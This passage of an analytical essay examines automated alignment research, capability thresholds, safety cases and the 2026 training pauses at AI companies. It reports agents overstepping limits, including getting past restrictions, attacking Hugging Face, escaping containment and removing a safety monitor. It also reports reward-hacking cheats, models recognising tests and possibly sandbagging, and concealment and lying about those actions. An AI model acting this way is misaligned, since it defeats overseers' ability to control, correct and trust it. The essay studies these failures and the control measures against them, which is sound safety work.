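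The study is better evidence that agents can try many methods cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Trying many methods this way is close to Leike's suggestion that people could ask for a million ideas and keep the best.

Most of the agents' ideas were variations on known techniques. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which builds on published work. Agents that began with a human proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction, but both groups had read the same human research first. When the researchers required more novel methods, the winning method did much better in the simulated conversations on power-seeking but worse on flattery.

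### A model that trained a slightly stronger one

An early experiment tested whether a model can help align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair all ten failures in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of capability (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and brought the unfinished model to 65% on an automated audit. The version that Anthropic released, after full alignment training, reached 72%.

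This is encouraging for the first steps of the plan. However, the two models were almost equally capable, and Anthropic had already given the unfinished one some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also worked directly to raise the audit score, so the 65% may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved outside the audit. The audit covered only ten known failures, so it would miss any others, such as an aim that the model never revealed.

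### Questions without a fixed test

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that no benchmark can score. It used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

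One question, about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, bears on alignment. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had already studied it. The agent's paper scored 2 out of 6, a rejection. The other question was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it was built for. That agent's paper scored 1, a strong rejection.

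The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The result fits a wider trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which a model must use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

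The agents' judgement was much worse. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas because of small, weak experiments, then presented the negative results as findings. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than trying a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

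The agent studying personas found one result that interested the experts. Betley and colleagues had shown that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. A human team could follow up on this result, even though the agent's paper was poor.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running on different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

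The experiments are a weak test of Leike's view that judging research is easier than doing it. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended accepting either paper, which was correct. But neither paper was good, so nobody knows whether the program would have recommended accepting a good one.

A larger experiment also found that AI agents' work was careful but less original. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 936 agents spent 12 weeks producing one study each, on subjects that included interpretability. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' papers scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human ones. Reviews based on the text alone also missed errors that running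 the code revealed.

That last finding supports Bowkis and colleagues' worry about unnoticed errors. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the graders could tell that the agents had failed because they had spent months on the same questions, which few readers of automated research will have done.

### Research inside the companies

AI companies can observe far more automated research than outside academics, but they are measuring themselves. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

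The agents still often needed help. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's figures don't separate alignment research from other work.

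Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research "led" by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on internal messages and documents, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. None of the work it measured was fully autonomous. Because the estimate measures who did the work, the share could rise even if the research didn't improve.

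The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law. Human review is likely to limit alignment research sooner wherever people have to judge an argument and can't run a test.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

The most striking results have been in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by an early version of its model GPT-6 Astra to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. According to Quartz (2026), every step of all ten proofs passed a check in Lean, a programming language for computer-verifiable proofs. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution, but on the day of the release the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that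 much on without success.

A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family answered one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in eleven. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service. Nearly all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

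Much of this remains unverified. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians have not confirmed the most famous claims listed in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate computation.

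It is also hard to confirm how the model found the results, because OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advised treating the single-prompt claims as unverified until others could use the model. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group did not endorse the proofs. The group has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

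This work appears to have produced no alignment results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists Astra's fields as high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and combinatorics. The October manuscripts add number theory, operator algebras and mathematical physics, among others. Some of this could help secure computers, but none of it concerns what an AI system aims to do.

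The likely reason is that alignment has few problems that are stated exactly, with agreement on what would count as a solution. Mathematicians had done both for their problems, often stating them decades earlier. In alignment, stating the problem exactly is usually the hard part, as Carlsmith pointed out.

Writing such statements could now be more useful, because systems that can prove them may already exist. For example, Cohen and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that a model of the world needs more memory if it tracks outside events. A system could try to prove this for a precisely defined class of environments, but people would still have to decide whether that class resembles the real world.

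### Evidence about limited systems

All of these AI systems were general models, and most had wide access to tools. Their work is evidence of what AI systems can do before any sharp left turn. None of the studies compared them with myopically trained, narrow or boxed systems, so it is still unknown how much those limits would hinder alignment research.

The results suggest that the usefulness level for repairing known failures in small models is below the danger level, since Claude Opus 4.8 could do this work and people could still correct and retrain it. For open-ended research, the usefulness level is somewhere above Opus 4.8's capabilities, and nobody knows whether it is still below the danger level.

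Some results also suggest which limits would barely hinder alignment research. In the study of automated alignment researchers, removing internet access made no detectable difference when agents worked on flattery. Removing the survey of published research reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that an agent with a good library of research could do such work offline. It would still need permission to write and run code, so it would be much less restricted than an oracle.

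The same work divides naturally into short steps, since each round began a new session, lasted a limited time and ended with a score. A developer could therefore use myopic training without asking an overseer to forecast anything. An agent could still cheat within a round, for instance by copying a test's format into its training data.

The mathematical results are the closest to what an oracle could do, although the model that produced them was a general one.

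Truly narrow systems have contributed to safety research only as tools. O'Brien and colleagues used a trained classifier to find documents about dangerous biology, and developers routinely use reward models in training. Such systems do one fixed job in research that people have designed, and none of them chose a question or proposed a method.

### Whether capabilities research has gained more

The best evidence on capabilities comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As AP reported, the researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They believed help from AI was a large part of the reason, and confidently ruled out growth in the computing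 power used for training as the cause.

The estimate has important weaknesses. It may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining what drove the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

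Nobody has published a comparable estimate for alignment research. Asking researchers how much faster they work would be a poor substitute. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, warns that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

The division of computing power gives a rough indication of where research effort goes. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research. The share was higher, about 12%, for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. As Carlsmith noted, many alignment experiments need less computing power, so safety's share of the results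 could be larger than its share of computing power.

AI agents have succeeded in both capabilities and alignment research when a fixed score could guide them. Among the examples Kirgis and colleagues list, agents beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. They also beat people working under limits at an alignment problem, finding ways for weak models to supervise stronger ones. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes this work as an earlier experiment with Claude. How much each field gains from agents depends on how much of its work has such a score, and that share is probably larger in capabilities research.

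The gap could widen as models improve. The failures in the Anthropic study appeared quickly enough for agents to test hundreds of methods, but more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. An agent can run 48 half-hour tests in a day, while 48 three-day tests would take it almost five months. The researchers therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. OpenAI also says it cannot assume that alignment and safety will keep pace.

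## How would developers know where to stop?

Every plan to keep a system below the danger level depends on knowing roughly where that level lies. Carlsmith suggests finding out through tests of dangerous abilities and motives, forecasts based on past trends, and structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused or delayed work on their most capable models several times, but rarely because of a test result.

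### Capability gained after training

Developers often measure a model's capability when its training ends. Its parameters then stay fixed, but its capability can keep rising because it also depends on the input the model receives and what people connect it to.

Memory is the simplest example. A model that keeps notes can build on its earlier work, so its knowledge may grow for as long as people use it. Safety measures that worked at first could fail once it has learned enough. Denying the model a memory may not prevent this, since people publish and act on its outputs, and some of that material comes back to the model as input.

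Better instructions can have a similar effect. A few worked examples in a prompt can bring out a skill that the model had but did not display. An explanation of how to reason step by step might let it do a week's worth of thinking with the computation that a day's worth used to take. The model could also look for such improvements on its own, by trying out prompts or giving parts of a job to copies of itself.

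Gains could be abrupt where one weak skill holds back many strong ones. Suppose a task needs six skills, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at each of five but only 10% of the time at the sixth. If the skills are independent, the model completes the task about 8% of the time (0.95⁵ × 0.1). Raising the sixth skill to 90% raises this to about 70%. Situational awareness could be the weak skill. A model that already knew a lot about computer security could plan far better once it understood that it was running on the servers of a company that was watching it.

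In all these cases the model improves outside the training process, which is one way capabilities could generalise far while alignment does not. Alignment methods that work by adjusting parameters could not correct for this, because nobody would be adjusting the parameters.

The software around a model can already make a large difference to its test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's new leading model, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, measured the same model at 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare developers' models. The higher score relied on features OpenAI designed to manage what information a model keeps available during a long task.

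A limit set at training therefore needs a margin. If a system has capability c when training ends, and memory, tools and better instructions could later add up to Δ, the developer needs

U ≤ c and c + Δ < D.

Such a system is possible only if the distance between U and D is greater than Δ. Developers can reduce Δ by withholding memory and tools, but this usually makes the system less useful. They lose most of that control if they publish the parameters, because anyone can then add the tools.

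### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon. METR estimates how long software tasks take human experts, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of 3 hours or less.

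A reliable estimate needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, and METR had few very long ones. This shortage became a serious problem when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, for example by extracting the expected answer to a task instead of working it out. The horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

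| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the lowest and highest estimates for this one model are more than 16 months of progress apart, and the middle interval spans almost three years of progress.

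METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable inference, but a trend gives developers no warning of a sudden departure from it, which is the event they most need to detect under an avoidance strategy.

In November, METR published results from a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. According to Faisal, leading models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, but none reached the required standard on work that calls for judgement. The METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

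In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that time horizons exaggerate what models can do. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. The length of real work tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

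Naam's evidence is more relevant to the usefulness level than to the danger level. Open-ended alignment research is messy work, so his lower figures probably better predict when a model could do it. Breaking into a computer system is more like a benchmark task, because the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has succeeded. If models keep improving faster at tasks with a clear result, they may become able to escape correction before they can do the research people want from them.

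### Tests that models recognise

A model that knows it is in a test may behave well for that reason alone. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such actions before acting. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

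A model that can recognise tests could seem much safer than it is. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, developers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of those they run, one-twentieth of the true rate. A scheming model that recognised a test of its abilities could also do badly on purpose, which would make it seem less capable than it is.

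METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment. METR was still somewhat reassured by the model's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and concealment, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training had hidden cheating in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

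A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because it might have learned to evade detection. METR says outsiders cannot rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

OpenAI's next model had far fewer visible faults on at least one test. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

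Astra may well be better behaved, but the test was based on a single known incident. A clean record is also weak evidence about rare failures. After n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million uses. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

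### Measuring how well a model predicts

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on how a model chooses to act. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text or code. Over N tokens, its logarithm is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better prediction. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

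Pachocki published values for internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he calls transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. A model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems that the company had been giving its models for over a year. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

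He suggests that developers commit to limits based partly on perplexity, which they would not cross until they could monitor and understand their models better. Developers could check such a limit continuously during training, but setting it is harder because someone has to say which value is dangerous. Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity values.

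Perplexity also reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, though they were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's value would have permitted almost all of that progress.

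Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of its graph is an artefact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful. A sharp fall in perplexity would be a good reason to slow down and test for new abilities, but a steady value would not show that a system was safe.

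### What companies do at a threshold

The safety policies of AI companies set capability thresholds at which the company must take stronger precautions. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of these policies. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards were insufficient. A company that reached a threshold therefore had to halt only if it judged its safeguards inadequate.

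OpenAI had to make this judgement in 2026. On 7 August, it determined that its model Astra might have reached Critical, the highest level for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. It confirmed the finding on 1 September. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. It reserved the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

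Restricting access this way mainly protects against customers who would misuse the model. It protects less against an agent with its own aims, which would be a threat inside the company as soon as training made it capable enough. OpenAI responded to that threat by requiring stricter isolation for Astra's training and tests, and monitoring whenever the model used tools. A significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused in August until they met the new standard, so the threshold did stop some work.

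Anthropic's policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company dropped the pledge before reaching a comparable point. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change avoids giving a reckless rival the lead, but it makes a pause least likely in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

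A company may also be unable to tell whether it has reached a threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A company that had set its limit at a doubling could not tell from such an estimate which side of the limit it was on. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

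### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did stop work at several points from the summer onwards.

| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | How long, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Internal use of a long-running model | Incidents that its tests had missed | Length not given; new tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI, July | Model use in research clusters for jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Attack on Hugging Face | Varied by job; tighter isolation |
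| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack, and Astra's possible Critical level | Two weeks; stronger security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | OpenAI made smaller runs first to check behaviour and safeguards |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Apparently, break-ins during evaluations | Several weeks for the training |
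| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days; repairs after a test of its defences |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Shelved, while other models continued |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard that it set for itself | At least six weeks, until January |

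A measured threshold contributed only to the August pauses, and an incident happened at the same time. Only the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed from failed alignment tests, and it stopped a release rather than training. Most of the other pauses were responses to incidents.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first of them. Earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one kept trying. In one case it spent an hour getting past a restriction and then posted its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this persistence because they were designed for models that worked for shorter periods.

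OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This was good evidence that OpenAI had fixed the failures it knew about. It was harder to test whether the fixes generalise to new failures, and OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

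OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the August pause, also sets a rule for stopping. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers, which is substantial but manageable for a large company.

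The September pause tested whether OpenAI could stop a model. A monitor detected the incident, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed. By November, OpenAI was using a central system called Control Room, which halts a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until staff restore it.

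The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that that pause ended on 1 October, when training and internal use resumed. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found several ways out, which OpenAI closed, and it barred the models from the internet. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more determined or more capable agent might still find one.

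The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. One weakness could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

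Anthropic's November delay was the only one that the company attributed to neither an incident nor a test. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

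Outsiders cannot easily check how much work the delay stopped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time on their later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. An outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing records could settle the question.

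Incidents are a clearer signal to stop than test scores, because nobody has to argue about how to count the result when a model gets out of a restricted environment. But companies can learn of incidents late. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists three break-ins by Google's Gemini in May 2026 that Google disclosed only in September, after a newspaper enquired. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and identified the three organisations that Claude had broken into.

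Stopping after an incident works only if the first serious incidents happen below the danger level. The 2026 incidents did, since people could still contain the agents and retrain the models. If capability rises gradually, incidents may continue to happen before systems reach that level. But under Soares's account, the most dangerous change comes with little warning, and a scheming system would avoid causing an incident until it expected to succeed.

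### Arguing that it is safe to continue

A safety case could give developers a reason to stop before anything goes wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases for decisions about development, including training, as well as deployment.

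In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs could continue. A developer would then have to stop unless it could show that the next stage was safe, whereas under a threshold policy it continues unless tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Three incompatible time horizons do not show that a model has crossed a threshold, but they would also make it hard to argue that its successor will stay below one.

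In a safety case for a limited system, a developer might argue that the next stage of training will not produce a model able to escape correction. This would require forecasting the model's capability at the end of that stage and adding a margin for later gains from tools and memory. The developer could also argue that isolation and monitoring would hold even if the forecast were wrong. Neither argument requires the model to have good aims, but the first relies on test results, which a model could distort by deliberately underperforming.

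Forecasting is the weakest part. According to Pachocki, OpenAI did not know beforehand which abilities would appear as its models' predictions improved. Developers could divide a training run into short stages, write down what they expect from each, and test the model before starting the next. A result far above the forecast would be a reason to stop, even if the model was still below every named threshold. Shorter stages would limit how far capability could rise between tests, but they would not help with an ability that nobody thought to test.

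The value of a safety case also depends on who judges it. The Insider reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A company that approves its own safety cases has a commercial interest in the outcome. Pachocki wants developers to agree on standards for having people try to find flaws in a safety case before a model is first used. Amodei has called for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, and for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

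Existing outside evaluations fall short of this. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

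## What would a halt buy, and could it hold?

If one company or country stops training, its rivals can continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let other countries continue, one of them would probably catch up within a couple of years.

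A longer halt would have to bind nearly everyone, which would be very hard to arrange. Whether it is worth attempting depends partly on what people would do with the time.

### What the time is for

MIRI's *The Problem* puts the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. After two decades of work on alignment, MIRI thinks the field is nowhere near able to give a superintelligence the aims its developers intend. Its leaders would therefore use a halt to make people more intelligent, and have those people solve alignment. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, they hope for researchers who "never optimistically believe some plan will work when it won't".

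Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, partly because the enhanced people would still do research at the speed of a biological brain. Emulated brains would avoid that limit but are also far off. A much larger effort could bring them closer, since he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on them directly. He warns that enhanced humans could seek power for the same instrumental reasons as an AI system.

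Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the main purpose of a halt is alignment research on real AI systems. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so a halt that relied on them alone might have to last a very long time. Automated researchers could do far more in a few years if the halt allowed them enough computing power and access to capable models.

Some critics of pauses doubt that this research would flourish. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, and they mostly did theory and small experiments. A halt that took existing models away would bring those conditions back. But if researchers kept the current models, which deceive people and break out of test environments, they could study them for years without training a more capable one. It is less certain that the lessons would apply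 to the next generation, and Soares and Carlsmith disagree about this.

The same critics argue that alignment research and capabilities research are almost inseparable, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful. If they are right, whoever runs a halt must either forbid some alignment research or accept some progress in capabilities.

Carlsmith would accept AI progress in stages, rather than one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Developers would stop at each new level of capability until they met a safety standard for the next one, and someone would have to define that standard and judge whether they had met it. MIRI's plan is simpler to write into law, but it requires a halt lasting decades. Carlsmith doubts that such a halt would hold, and he expects that even enhanced researchers would eventually have to experiment on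 real AI systems.

### What delay costs

A halt also postpones whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises average life expectancy when

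(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the AI risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, and a successful launch would cut the yearly death rate from m₀ to m₁. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

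If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should not wait. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%. With these values, if AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is a little over three years.

Carlsmith uses a similar rule, under which another year of delay is worthwhile if the AI risk falls during that year by more than the background risk that a safe superintelligence would remove. But he thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom gets his rate by spreading everyone's death evenly over 40 years, but his own count of 170,000 deaths a day gives a rate close to Carlsmith's. The lower rate is the better estimate for a delay of a few years. Over several decades, the rate would rise as the people alive today grew old.

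The example of a 20% risk that falls by a fifth each year shows how much the background rate matters.

| Year of delay | AI risk at the start of the year | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 points |
| 3 | 12.8% | 2.56 points |
| 4 | 10.2% | 2.05 points |
| 8 | 4.2% | 0.84 points |
| 9 | 3.4% | 0.67 points |
| 17 | 0.56% | 0.11 points |
| 18 | 0.45% | 0.09 points |

Delay is worthwhile for three years at Bostrom's 2.5% and for eight at Carlsmith's 0.75%. The fall in the ninth year is only 0.67 points, which is less than Carlsmith's figure.

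Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would instead use the yearly chance that a different catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation. Carlsmith puts this at 0.1%, or about 10% over a century. At that rate, delay is worthwhile for 17 years. He gives great weight to future generations and concludes that a well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for at least several years.

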